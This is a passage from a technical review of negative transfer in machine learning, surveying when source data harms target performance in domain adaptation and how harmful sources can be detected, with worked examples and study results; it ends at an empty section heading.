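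| DAN | matches feature statistics | +0.1 | −4.7 |
| DCORAL | matches feature correlations | 0.0 | −5.1 |
| DANN | discriminator | +3.0 | −7.4 |
| ADDA | discriminator, separate extractors | +4.4 | −9.6 |
| PADA | discriminator, for partly shared classes | +2.0 | −8.1 |
| GTA | discriminator and image generator | −2.7 | −10.6 |

TCA and KMM ran only on the digit and Office-31 tasks, so their averages are not comparable with the rest. Harm was also more common than the averages suggest. DANN's average gap of +3.0 includes a gap of −19.2 from Webcam to DSLR, a very similar pair, but its gaps on the other seven tasks were all positive. Across the six deep methods, 35 of 48 gaps were positive without the gate, compared with 4 with it, and none of those 4 exceeded 0.8 points.

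DAN and DCORAL, which match the domains without a discriminator, had smaller gaps than DANN, ADDA and PADA. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks with a discriminator match the domains more completely and so carry over more of what is wrong in the source.

An ablation of the gated network on the Amazon-to-DSLR task averaged results over four settings with noise of 0.3 or 0.7. DANN reached 61.7% and its target-only version 65.2%. A network with the gate but no feature matching reached 67.3%, and the complete method reached 71.2%. In these settings, matching helped once the gate had reduced the influence of the corrupted examples.

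In one setting, with noise of 0.3 and 10% of the labels, the gate reached only 60.7%, while DANN reached 85.4% after the experimenters removed the corrupted source images by hand. The 85.4% is hard to interpret, since plain DANN reached only 78.6% on the whole uncorrupted source. But the gap suggests that a few target labels are not enough for the gate to find most of the corrupted examples.

### Random labels and moved boundaries

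These results are good evidence that unreliable source labels can make DANN worse than its target-only version. They are weaker evidence about boundary drift, because random labels do not move the boundary. If replacement labels are drawn evenly from all 31 classes, then at noise of 0.9 an image keeps its correct label with probability 0.129 and gets any particular wrong one with probability 0.029, so the correct label is still more than four times as likely as any other. With unlimited source data, the best source classifier would therefore agree with the best target classifier, as in the earlier example of existing users whose labels were only weaker. The harm arises because the network fits the wrong labels in a limited set of examples.

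In a disagreement like the one over promotions, by contrast, the wrong labels are all wrong in the same way, so more data would only reinforce the error. The gate could in principle give such examples low weights too, but the experiments did not test this. The gap of +4.6 points on the uncorrupted Amazon images is closer to what a practitioner would see, but nobody has established whether it comes from labelling, class proportions or a poor match between the photographs.

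Another set of runs distorted images but left every label correct. They used only the Webcam-to-DSLR pair.

| Setting | DAN gap | DANN gap | GTA gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of source images distorted, 10% of target labels | −29.3 | −30.8 | −33.5 |
| All source images distorted, 30% of target labels | −6.2 | −6.5 | −8.0 |

Distorting every image did no harm on its own, as every gap stayed negative. On the same pair with 30% of the target labels, DANN's gap was +8.2 when both kinds of noise were at 0.9, so the random labels probably made a helpful source harmful. Whether distorted images would be as harmless for a less similar pair, such as Amazon and DSLR, remains untested.

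In the first results table, the row with no target labels is weak evidence about harm, because its baseline is close to guessing. The gap of −9.7 points in that row is for a network that classifies only 12.9% of images correctly.

### Adaptation compared with the unadapted model

Most research on unlabelled adaptation therefore compares the adapted classifier with the unadapted source classifier. This comparison measures the effect of adaptation, not the benefit of transfer over training on the target alone. If the source classifier is right on 80% of target examples, the adapted one on 78% and a target-only one on 60%, adaptation has lowered accuracy even though transfer still helps. Below, harm means performing worse than the unadapted source classifier.

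In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) compared 20 adaptation methods that do not use deep networks, choosing their settings without target labels. On simulated data where only the class proportions changed, the unadapted classifier was 85% accurate. Three methods that move source points onto target points by optimal transport, which matches two distributions at the least total distance, reached only 57–60%. When the features within each class changed instead, the same methods raised accuracy from 66% to 81–82%, about the same as a classifier trained on labelled target data.

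Real data showed the same split. One of the three transport methods raised accuracy on newsgroup posts from 59% to 83%, but lowered it on Amazon reviews, where the class proportions differ, from 70% to 62%. Simple linear alignments gave smaller gains but were safer. Practitioners seldom use these methods, which Lalou and colleagues suggest may be because the settings are hard to choose and the results can be worse than with no adaptation.

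*Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) reports a similar problem with a network that estimates particle energies from detector signals. In one test, the source and target differed only in how common each energy was. The unadapted network already did as well on the target as it would have if the domains had matched, and adaptation made its predictions worse. The paper concludes that one should not adapt to this kind of shift.

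DANN is still in use. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) included it among ten candidate methods in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, which tested ways to choose among adapted models without target labels. Over seven transfers between brain-scan or chest X-ray datasets, the best available model averaged 90.8% accuracy. Models chosen with the best single label-free score averaged 81.5%, and a vote among many models raised this to 84.5%. A hospital without labels may therefore be unable to identify a good adapted model even when one exists.

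### Source-free adaptation

DANN needs the source data during adaptation, but the data are often unavailable, for example because a licence limits medical images to one use or because the dataset is too large to ship with the model. Source-free methods start from the trained source model and unlabelled target examples. Many of them have the source model label the target examples, then continue training on these pseudo-labels, usually favouring the confident ones.

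Under boundary drift, high confidence is not a reliable sign that a pseudo-label is correct. In the earlier example with the source boundary at 0.6, the provider's filter gives every message it delivers a 90% probability of being wanted, including those between 0.5 and 0.6. For the new user, 90% of the messages in that range are spam. A method that keeps only confident pseudo-labels keeps the ones in that range, so the retrained filter has the same boundary at 0.6.

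*Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) restates a theorem that when the target is a shifted copy of the source, the source classifier can be confidently wrong in a region where the error rate of its pseudo-labels approaches 100%. Training methods designed for random label noise may then fail. The theorem assumes that the entire target shifts uniformly, a condition most applications would not meet.

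In experiments, confident predictions can also be wrong. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) reports that SHOT, an early source-free method, and the later TPDS produce noticeably less accurate labels than the method it proposes, even among their most confident predictions. The proposed method uses a vision-language model, trained on images together with text, in addition to the source model. This adds information that neither the source model nor the unlabelled target data contains.

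Source-free methods can still do harm. When an image can have several labels, a method designed for single labels may do worse than the unadapted model, according to *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026). *Iterative Collaborative Source-free Adaptation for Unseen Face Forgery Detection* (2026) adapts five source models to a new type of fake video and then combines their scores. On three targets, the combined detector got worse even though the five models improved on average. For one of these targets, fakes made with the program Wav2Lip, the only well-matched model improved from 72.9% to 84.1% on a ranking measure, but the four poorly matched models outweighed it in the combined score.

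Papers in this area sometimes use "negative transfer" in different senses. *Attention Residual Fusion Network with Contrast for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Shao, Zhang and Wang, 2025) attributes it to cluttered image backgrounds and presents a network that attends to the main object. The network outperforms other source-free methods, but comparing their accuracies does not show whether any of these methods has a positive gap.

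### Test-time adaptation

Test-time methods adapt a model while it is in use, one batch of unlabelled examples at a time. The simplest method uses the current batch to recalculate the averages and variances that normalise the network's internal features. This is a basic form of feature matching because it gives target features the same average and spread that source features had in training. Tent, a widely used method, does this and then adjusts the network to make its predictions on the batch more confident.

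Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three such methods on 75 combinations of image corruption and severity. On average, the simple method gained 12.2 points of accuracy over the unadapted model, and Tent gained 13.3. On the hardest combination, Tent raised accuracy from 27% to 67%. But each method did worse than the unadapted model on six or seven combinations, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast on which that model was already at least 90% accurate. At the mildest brightness setting, Tent lost 1.1 points. The study covers only one dataset and one source model, and corrupting an image does not change its label, so the low rate of harm does not carry over to boundary drift.

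Losses can be much larger when correlated test examples arrive together. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that Tent improved accuracy for all 15 types of corruption on three benchmarks, with average gains of 14% to 23%. But when neighbouring test examples were very strongly correlated, it improved accuracy for none of the 15, and accuracy fell by 12.65%. This is probably because a correlated batch contains few classes, so normalising it to the source's average distorts the features in the same way as matching domains with different class proportions.

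Long streams can also hurt performance, though the evidence is mixed. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no decline over 256 batches without a reset. *BP-TTA* (2026) reports that Tent and another method, CoTTA, collapsed to very high error rates on changing sequences from ImageNet-C, a harder benchmark with many more classes.

Adaptation has less to correct when the starting model is stronger. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP with seven methods that adapt a model to one image at a time. SigLIP is a vision-language model that can classify images without further training. On ten fine-grained datasets, unadapted SigLIP averaged 73.9% accuracy. Only one method beat it, by 0.2 points, and the worst averaged 68.9%. On ImageNet and four variants of it, six of the seven methods improved the average, by up to 4.5 points, so the same method can help SigLIP on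 one group of datasets and harm it on another.

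## Negative transfer observed in real datasets

In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, the greatest harm came from labels that the experimenters had corrupted. Sources with uncorrupted labels can also do harm, but measuring how often requires many source-target pairs and a target-only baseline for each target. Rosenstein and colleagues had both in their 2005 study of meeting invitations. Nobody had corrupted the labels, so the harm they found came from differences between the people in the study. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced naive Bayes with a form of logistic regression.

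### The same source can help one model and harm another

Rao and Chimalakonda (2026) counted the project pairs in which transfer hurt bug localization, the task of ranking a project's source files by how likely each is to contain the fault described in a bug report. A new project has few past bugs to train on, so its developers might add bugs from an older project. The study covers 63 ordered source-target pairs from 13 open-source Python projects. For each pair, they trained a target-only baseline on about 20% of the target project's bugs (24 to 271 bugs) and a transfer model on those same bugs plus all of the source project's.

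Rao and Chimalakonda tested three models:

- BLAZE compares reports and files using the output of a network already trained on code, and learns only small adjustments to it.
- TRANP-CNN learns from scratch to score each pair of report and file.
- COOBA represents files as graphs and uses DANN's gradient reversal layer to match source and target features.

The measure is mean reciprocal rank. A report scores 1 if the model ranks a correct file first, 1/2 if the first correct file is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Rao and Chimalakonda count a pair as negative transfer if the source lowers the mean by more than 0.01.

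| Model | Target-only score | Score with source | Pairs with any loss | Pairs with a loss above 0.01 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAZE | 0.269 | 0.298 | 25 of 63 | 19 of 63 | 0.045 |
| COOBA | 0.138 | 0.156 | 28 of 63 | 19 of 63 | 0.240 |
| TRANP-CNN | 0.165 | 0.214 | 12 of 63 | 6 of 63 | 0.040 |

Transfer improved the average scores of all three models, BLAZE, COOBA and TRANP-CNN, but two did worse on 30% of the source-target pairs and the third on 10%. Most losses were small. The largest occurred when COOBA used wagtail, a web publishing system, as the source for docker/compose, a tool for running software in containers. With about 117 target bugs, COOBA's score fell from 0.445 to 0.205. On the same pair, BLAZE improved from 0.437 to 0.453 and TRANP-CNN fell from 0.478 to 0.457. Any two models agreed on whether a pair was helpful, harmful or neutral in only 44–54% of cases,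 so a source that harms one model may well help another.

Feature matching may have contributed to COOBA's heavy loss, but the study cannot isolate its effect because the models also differ in their inputs. Rao and Chimalakonda also had to rebuild COOBA and did not tune how strongly it matches features. BLAZE, which does no feature matching, had just as many harmed pairs.

Each training run was done only once, so chance alone would push some pairs past the 0.01 threshold. Pairs with the same target also share one baseline run, so a lucky baseline for a project that is the target in 12 pairs would make many sources look harmful at once. When results are averaged over each target's sources, 10 of 13 target projects gained with TRANP-CNN, 7 with BLAZE and 6 with COOBA. Only TRANP-CNN's average gain remains statistically significant when the analysis accounts for shared targets.

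Rao and Chimalakonda also trained the models on source bugs alone. BLAZE scored 0.210, COOBA 0.027 and TRANP-CNN 0.038, all well below their scores when trained only on target bugs. Reusing a source model unchanged therefore caused negative transfer on average for all three models, although adding the same source data to the target bugs usually helped.

Earlier papers on this task compared transfer with a model trained on most of the target's labels. In that comparison, BLAZE scores 0.298 with the source and 20% of the target bugs, and 0.344 with 80% of the target bugs and no source. The difference is not a negative transfer gap, because the second model has four times as many target labels.

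### Gains for some classes and losses for others

A source often contains only some of the classes that the target classifier must recognise. Patel and Yin (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Avian Bioacoustics Under Sparse Positive Labels*, studied this problem with sound recordings. Their target was 739 labelled five-second windows from the competition dataset BirdCLEF+ 2026, and the task was to identify which of 234 species are calling in each window. Only 75 of the species have a confirmed call in any window.

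The target-only baseline extracted features with an audio network trained on other sounds, then fitted a logistic classifier for each species. Patel and Yin measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when windows with a confirmed call rank above the rest. The baseline averaged 0.491 across species in five-fold cross-validation. Patel and Yin then added recordings from one external source at a time.

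| Source | Target species covered | All species, with source | Covered species, target only | Covered species, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNatSounds | 183 | 0.504 | 0.480 | 0.518 |
| WABAD | 96 | 0.499 | 0.275 | 0.374 |
| BirdCLEF 2021 | 34 | 0.485 | 0.440 | 0.605 |
| BirdSet PER | 23 | 0.483 | 0.176 | 0.235 |
| BirdSet NES | 19 | 0.466 | 0.349 | 0.444 |

BirdCLEF 2021 and the two BirdSet collections caused negative transfer, lowering the overall score. Every source improved the score for the species it covered, so the losses came from the other species. The sources rank in the same order by overall score as by coverage, from iNatSounds to BirdSet NES. This supports missing classes as an explanation, but there are only five sources, and they differ in other ways, such as region and recording method.

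Patel and Yin suggest incomplete annotation as the other cause. A recording may be labeled with only one species while others call in the background. If training treats the unlabeled species as absent, even with a low weight, the classifier learns to overlook them. No experiment varied annotation and coverage separately.

The number of harmful sources depends on the measure. Patel and Yin also report average precision over a single ranking of all window-species pairs, which doesn't weight species equally. On this measure, all five sources lowered the score, from 0.630 to between 0.540 and 0.590. A single ranking works only if scores are comparable across species, and extra positive examples for some species probably inflate those species' scores relative to the rest.

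The losses in the table are small. Patel and Yin report significance tests only for the gains on covered species, and only WABAD's gain was significant. But the same three sources also lowered the average over species under a second method, which combined the predictions of target-only and source-trained models. This method scored 0.572 without any source and between 0.549 and 0.568 with each of the three. Both methods used the same 739 windows, so the second result only partly confirms the first.

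### Harm without any target labels

A large language model can classify text without labelled examples, so even when there are no target labels, transfer from a source has to outperform a much stronger baseline than in the image experiments.

In *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked eleven such models to assign company texts to the four themes of a climate-reporting framework: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The source was 1,000 labelled passages from annual and sustainability reports. The target was 593 shorter texts from a published list of example disclosures, and the models received no target labels. The baseline was the same model with the same instructions but no labelled examples in its prompt.

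The table shows the average gain over that baseline, in percentage points of macro-F1. Macro-F1 combines missed texts and false alarms into one score for each theme, then averages the scores over the four themes.

| Source examples in the prompt | Gain on source texts | Gain on target texts | Models harmed on target texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed examples chosen at random | +2.9 | +2.3 | 2 of 11 |
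| Examples that share words with the text | +8.0 | +0.5 | 4 of 11 |
| Examples with a similar meaning | +7.9 | +1.0 | 4 of 11 |

Choosing similar examples worked far better than choosing at random on the source, but slightly worse on the target. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned four models, which raised the score by 14.1 points on the source but only 3.7 on the target. A developer who picked the best method on the source texts would therefore rarely have picked the best one for the target.

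The last column shows harm relative to using no source examples, not just a smaller gain. Llama 4 Scout had the largest loss, 4.0 points. Both ways of choosing similar examples harmed the same four models, including three of the four that did best on the target texts without examples. Random examples caused two losses, each of at most half a point.

Retrieval relies on similar texts having the same label. Li and colleagues found that when the source and target differed, similar examples with the correct label helped less, but those with a wrong label still misled the models about as much. Class proportions also differed. Strategy accounts for 62% of the source texts, while risk management, the largest theme in the target, accounts for 31% of the target texts.

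A smaller experiment in the same paper does include training on target labels. A few of the models were trained on labelled texts from either the collection they were tested on or the other one. Training on the target collection, which had 351 or 800 labelled texts available, gave better results in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. Training only on the other collection was thus negative transfer in both directions, although one test set had only about 120 texts.

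### Local and imported models in hospitals

Hospitals face the same choice as the email provider when they decide whether to buy a prediction model or train their own. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) compares these options at three Dutch hospitals, using models that predict which intensive-care patients will die or need readmission. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 50.

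| Tested at | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Amsterdam UMC model | Maasstad and OLVG pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 70.9 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| OLVG | 68.9 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 69.7 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 71.1 |

Each hospital's own model had the highest score or tied with the pooled one. The imported models scored 0.3 to 6.8 points lower, although the smallest difference, for the OLVG model at Maasstad, is well within chance variation. Pooling neither helped nor harmed performance at Maasstad and OLVG. At Amsterdam UMC the pooled model was also an import, since it was trained on none of that hospital's patients, and it did only slightly better than the two single-hospital imports.

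Differences can be larger when the outcome is a staff decision. *Prediction across healthcare settings* (2021) predicts whether an emergency department will admit a patient. Models trained at the same site had an AUC of 87–94%, compared with 62–85% for ready-made models from another site. The drop in AUC was smaller between two children's hospitals. Some useful features, such as particular team members or postal codes, had meaning at only one hospital.

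*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (2024) reports a similar result for models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models built on data from many institutions did much worse at one hospital than models built there with the same method and the same kinds of data. A likely reason, according to the study, is that admission to intensive care depends on local beds, staff and protocols as well as on the child's condition. The same patient could therefore be sent to intensive care at one hospital but not at another, which is an example of posterior drift.

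These comparisons show negative transfer, not just a performance drop, under the convention for classifiers reused unchanged. However, they come from hospitals with enough records to train a good model of their own, so they provide little evidence about small or new hospitals. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients. An imported model can rank them well and still have the wrong threshold, as in the earlier screening example.

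### How often labels change in tabular data

None of the studies above measured how η differed between source and target. Tabular data, such as census records, provide more evidence on this. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. Their tasks included predicting income, health insurance coverage and the length of taxi rides.

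The paper investigates why accuracy fell by comparing errors after giving both domains the same mix of feature values. Any remaining difference in accuracy comes from a change in the labels given the features, which is posterior drift. Posterior drift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives a rounder figure of 80%.) The pairs come from only seven settings, each with a single source, so they are not independent.

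*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, an enlarged version of the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), was revised in 2025. It covers eight datasets and again finds that posterior drift is the most common kind of change. *When Shift Happens* (2025) finds covariate shift, label shift and posterior drift together in eight datasets from another benchmark, and attributes the mixture to factors not recorded in the data.

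Liu and colleagues report that an income classifier trained in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, where Spanish is the main language. Adding each person's English proficiency, which the original dataset had left out, reduced the drop to 2.1 points. The same feature made no significant difference when they moved the classifier to South Dakota.

These results are performance drops, and even a drop caused entirely by posterior drift can occur without harm, because η can move closer to 1/2 without changing which label is more likely. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also reports only a drop, of 0.003 to 0.060, when models pretrained for tabular prediction are tested on shifted data.

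Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring negative transfer with relative regret, which is the gap between the source classifier's target error and the lowest target error of any classifier in the same model class, divided by that lowest error. Relative regret was small in five widely used benchmarks that take the largest demographic group as the source and the smallest as the target. Because those benchmarks contained so little change in the labels, they built their own collection around differences between places and periods.

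Such figures assume plentiful target data, but transfer is most attractive when labels are scarce. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested the effect of 32 target labels on 7,650 pairs of US states in three census tasks. They trained a small network on the source state, using a language model's numerical representation of each record, and then fine-tuned it on the 32 examples. In the health insurance task, fine-tuning added 1.2 points on average over all pairs and 5.4 points on the 500 worst pairs, where the source fitted least well. These gains are measured against the same network before fine-tuning, so they do not show whether using the source was worse than training on the 32 labels alone.

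### What the harmful cases have in common

Plentiful target data is the best-supported explanation for a poor result from transfer. In the bug-localization study, projects with more labelled bugs gained less from a source, with rank correlations of −0.65 for TRANP-CNN, −0.56 for BLAZE and a weak −0.22 for COOBA. Projects with many bugs may also differ in other ways, and a smaller gain does not show that transfer caused harm. When Rosenstein and colleagues varied the number of labels for the same person, both the benefit and the harm from transfer shrank as labels increased.

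Source data can also hurt when there are few target labels. With 24 labelled bugs from the project xarray, adding data from the project lightning raised BLAZE's score from 0.326 to 0.545 but lowered COOBA's from 0.144 to 0.103. Some language models in the climate study did worse with source examples even though they had no target labels. Pretraining had already made their baseline strong, so the number of target labels only partly predicts how much a source can add.

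The evidence that changed labelling causes negative transfer is mostly indirect. Changed labelling is common in tabular data, but the tabular studies that measured it mostly reported performance drops rather than negative transfer. It is also a plausible cause in the hospital studies, where outcomes depend on local decisions, but none of the studies that found negative transfer measured it. Only the bird recordings directly support missing classes and incomplete annotation as causes, and the two occur together there.

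In the bug-localization study, Rao and Chimalakonda measured how much source and target features differed by training a classifier to tell the two sets of files apart. They found no significant correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the gain from transfer, but its accuracy was at least 97.6% for every pair, which left little variation to test. Comparing pairs by application area was more informative for BLAZE, which did worse with the source than without it in 13 of 33 pairs from different areas and in 6 of 30 pairs within data science.

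These studies do not support a general estimate of how often negative transfer occurs. On the same 63 pairs of projects, the rate ranged from 10% to 30% depending on the model, or from 19% to 44% if every loss is counted. Liu and colleagues' figure of 87.2% applies only to pairs with large accuracy drops. Selective reporting makes the rate harder to estimate, because researchers who propose a transfer method have reason to choose sources that suit it and may leave out those that failed. Rao and Chimalakonda found no earlier paper on cross-project bug localization that reported how often transfer did harm. Average gains like those in their own study can hide many harmful pairs.

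## Detecting a harmful source

A developer considering a source has to check whether using it would increase target-domain risk. How much the developer can learn from this check depends mainly on whether any target labels are available.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose two new users, Dina and Emil, sign up with the email provider. Both receive messages with promotional scores spread uniformly from 0 to 1, as the existing users do. Dina shares the existing users' boundary at 0.6, while Emil's is at 0.5. For both, the more probable label has probability 0.9 at every score.

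The provider's filter blocks everything above 0.6, so it misclassifies 10% of Dina's mail and 18% of Emil's. If a target-only filter would misplace the cut-off by 0.05 on average for either user, its expected error is 14%. The negative transfer gap is then −4 points for Dina and +4 points for Emil.

Before either user labels anything, the provider has two sets of messages from the same distribution, so any label-free test raises an alarm with the same probability, p, for both users. It gives a false alarm for Dina with probability p and misses the harm to Emil with probability 1 − p. These error probabilities always add up to 1, so the test is no better than raising alarms at random. More unlabelled messages would not help, because they only describe the feature distribution more precisely, and that distribution is the same for both users. For the same reason, the provider cannot estimate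 the joint error λ in the Ben-David bound without target labels.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar pair of targets to prove a limit on methods that return a set of possible labels. It adds that label-free guarantees remain possible under an assumption that links the target to the source, such as covariate shift or label shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version for accuracy. Knowing the full source distribution and the distribution of target features is enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions, also determines η_Q.

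Covariate shift and label shift both meet this condition, but the same data may fit either one. Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two overlapping normal distributions, and the earlier clinic example has the same form. In the development sample, the scores follow an equal mixture of two normal curves, one for the ill and one for the healthy. In the screened population, the same two curves have weights of 10% and 90%. This could be label shift, with only 10% of people ill, or covariate shift, with the probability of illness at each score unchanged.

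Raising the threshold from 0 to 1.10 lowers the error from 15.9% to 7.0% under label shift but raises it from 15.9% to about 22% under covariate shift. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so the clinic cannot tell from the scores alone whether to raise the threshold.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Accuracy estimates that use no target labels can still work well when their assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs a trained classifier, labelled source examples held back from training, and unlabelled target examples. The classifier gives every example a confidence score, such as the probability of its top label. If the classifier misclassifies 8% of the held-back source examples, ATC sets a threshold so that 8% of all the held-back examples score below it. If 15% of the target examples score below that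 threshold, ATC estimates the target error at 15%.

The method therefore assumes that the share of examples below this score matches the error rate in the target as well as in the source. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the true accuracy and the estimates from ATC and two simpler methods. One simpler method uses the classifier's average confidence as its estimate of accuracy. The other trains two networks on the same source data with different random settings and uses their disagreement rate as its estimate of the error.

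| Type of shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Living-17 has 17 broad classes of living things, each made up of several narrower ImageNet categories. In the last row, the target contains narrower categories absent from training, and even ATC's accuracy estimate is off by 11 points. Garg and colleagues also describe a simplified problem with one reliable feature and one misleading one. ATC is accurate there if only the misleading feature's correlation with the label changes, but overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks.

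Most of these tests changed the images but not the meaning of the labels, so they are weak evidence about boundary drift. ATC would estimate Emil's error at 10% instead of 18%, because his messages have the same features as the existing users' and so the same share falls below any confidence score. (The filter's confidence is 90% everywhere in this example, so ATC would have to break ties at random.) Disagreement would do even worse, because two filters trained on plenty of source data would both place the cut-off near 0.6 and hardly ever disagree.

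To detect negative transfer, the provider needs to compare the source classifier's error with that of a target-only baseline, so even an accurate estimate of the source classifier's error is not enough on its own.

A developer with several sources can check whether they agree. *Multi-source Learning for Target Population by High-dimensional Calibration* (Zhan, Kim and Qiu, 2025) provides a test for targets without labels, such as regions with weather records but no ozone monitors. The method assumes covariate shift, under which all suitable sources must give the same answer for the target, so if the answers differ, at least one source is unsuitable. But agreement does not show that any of the sources suits the target, since every group of existing users might share the boundary at 0.6 that is wrong for Emil.

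### Comparing losses with and without a source

With some target labels, the provider can compare models trained with and without each source. Trans-GLM, introduced by Tian and Feng (2021), in *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, does this for a family of models that includes linear regression for numerical outcomes and logistic regression for two-class problems. It is intended for data with many features, few of which matter. Its inputs are a labelled target sample, labelled samples from one or more sources, and a constant C₀ that sets how much extra loss to tolerate. Trans-GLM checks the sources as follows:

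1. Split the target sample at random into three equal parts.
2. For each part, fit one model to the other two parts alone. Then, for each source, fit another model to those two parts and the source together.
3. Measure the log loss of every model on the part left out, and average each model's loss over the three parts. For logistic regression, log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.
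4. Accept a source if its average loss exceeds the target-only average by at most C₀ times the standard deviation of the three target-only losses. If that standard deviation is below 0.01, use 0.01 instead.

Suppose the three target-only losses are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.62. Their average is 0.56 and their standard deviation is 0.06. If C₀ is 1, a source with an average loss of 0.60 passes, even though adding it made the predictions worse. The rule removes clearly bad sources but does not require evidence of a benefit. A source that looks slightly harmful in the comparison may still improve the final model, because after selecting the sources, Trans-GLM fits a pooled model and uses the target labels to correct its coefficients.

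Tian and Feng prove that, with a suitable C₀ and large enough samples, Trans-GLM can select exactly those sources whose coefficients are within some distance h of the target's, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The user does not need to supply h, but the theorem does not give a value for C₀. It also requires a clear separation between good and bad sources. For logistic regression, pooling with a bad source must move the coefficients away from the target's by at least some amount that does not shrink as the samples grow. The theorem therefore does not cover a source that differs only moderately from the target.

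In *Harnessing Source Heterogeneity for Cluster-Structured Transfer Learning*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied Trans-GLM to logistic models of suicide risk at 27 Connecticut hospitals. The data covered 636,758 patients, but the median hospital had only 65 who attempted suicide in the follow-up year, and one had 12. Dividing 12 cases into three parts leaves about four in each, so the target-only loss is a very unstable benchmark. At two hospitals with few recorded attempts, target-only models did no better than guessing.

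Yin and colleagues found that Trans-GLM only partly accounted for the differences between hospitals, because it treats all accepted sources alike. Their extension also groups hospitals with similar coefficients and refines the model using the target hospital's group. It predicted better than both the target-only model and Trans-GLM at most hospitals, with the largest gains at small or isolated ones. Simply dividing sources into useful and harmful can therefore discard information about how useful each one is.

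### Testing for a difference between models

Another approach is to test whether the source and target models differ. The traditional null hypothesis is that their coefficients are equal. Liu (2025), in *Testing relevant difference in high-dimensional linear regression with applications to detect transferability*, objects that this is too strict, because a source can help if its coefficients are merely close to the target's. With enough data, a good test of equality will detect even a negligible difference. Liu therefore sets a tolerance δ₀ and tests

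H₀: ‖β_P − β_Q‖ ≤ δ₀ against H₁: ‖β_P − β_Q‖ > δ₀,

where β_P and β_Q are the lists of source and target coefficients and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of their difference. The test is for linear regression with a numerical outcome, not for classification. In large samples, it rejects an acceptable source with a probability of at most the chosen level, such as 5%.

Liu takes the tolerance from earlier theory, in which transfer helps when δ₀ is well below √(s log d / n_Q), where d is the number of features, s the number that matter, and n_Q the number of target examples. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, this expression falls from 0.37 for 500 target examples to 0.12 for 5,000. A source that was close enough may therefore no longer be close enough as the target sample grows, just as a negative transfer gap can turn positive.

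Liu's test is less sensitive to differences along directions in which the features vary less, because it limits false rejections for every difference within the tolerance δ₀, including those along the direction of greatest variance. If the features have four times as much variance in that direction as in another, a difference along the second direction must exceed 4δ₀ before the test can reliably detect it. Liu reports that transfer models using the test to select sources had lower estimation and prediction errors than existing methods.

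Tests for classification also exist. *Testing Sufficiency for Transfer Learning* (2023) learns features from a source with several classes and tests whether they are sufficient for a two-class logistic regression on the target. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Two-Sample Testing for Regression Discrepancy and Model Misspecification in High Dimensions*, also cover logistic regression, but compare the source and target models' predictions instead of their coefficients. Their null hypothesis is that the average squared difference between the predictions does not exceed a tolerance Δ. They combine this test with a check that each model fits its own domain, because two badly fitting models can make similar predictions even when the true relationships differ.

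A source's closeness to the target by these measures does not determine its classification error there. The table compares two sources from the earlier examples for a user whose boundary is at 0.5. One source has its boundary at 0.6, and the other has the right boundary but weaker labels (η_P of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.1 and 0.9). Each row gives the result of using that source's exact probabilities on the target.

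| Measure | Source boundary at 0.6 | Right boundary, weaker labels |
|---|---|---|
| Excess classification error | 0.08 | 0 |
| Excess log loss | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Average squared difference in η | 0.064 | 0.09 |

The harmless source scores worse on both log loss and squared difference. With Δ set to 0.08, a perfectly accurate test of the squared difference would accept the source with the wrong boundary and reject the one with the right boundary. Trans-GLM could make a similar mistake because it compares log losses. A developer who cares only about the predicted labels should count errors instead.

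### Estimating the gain from transfer

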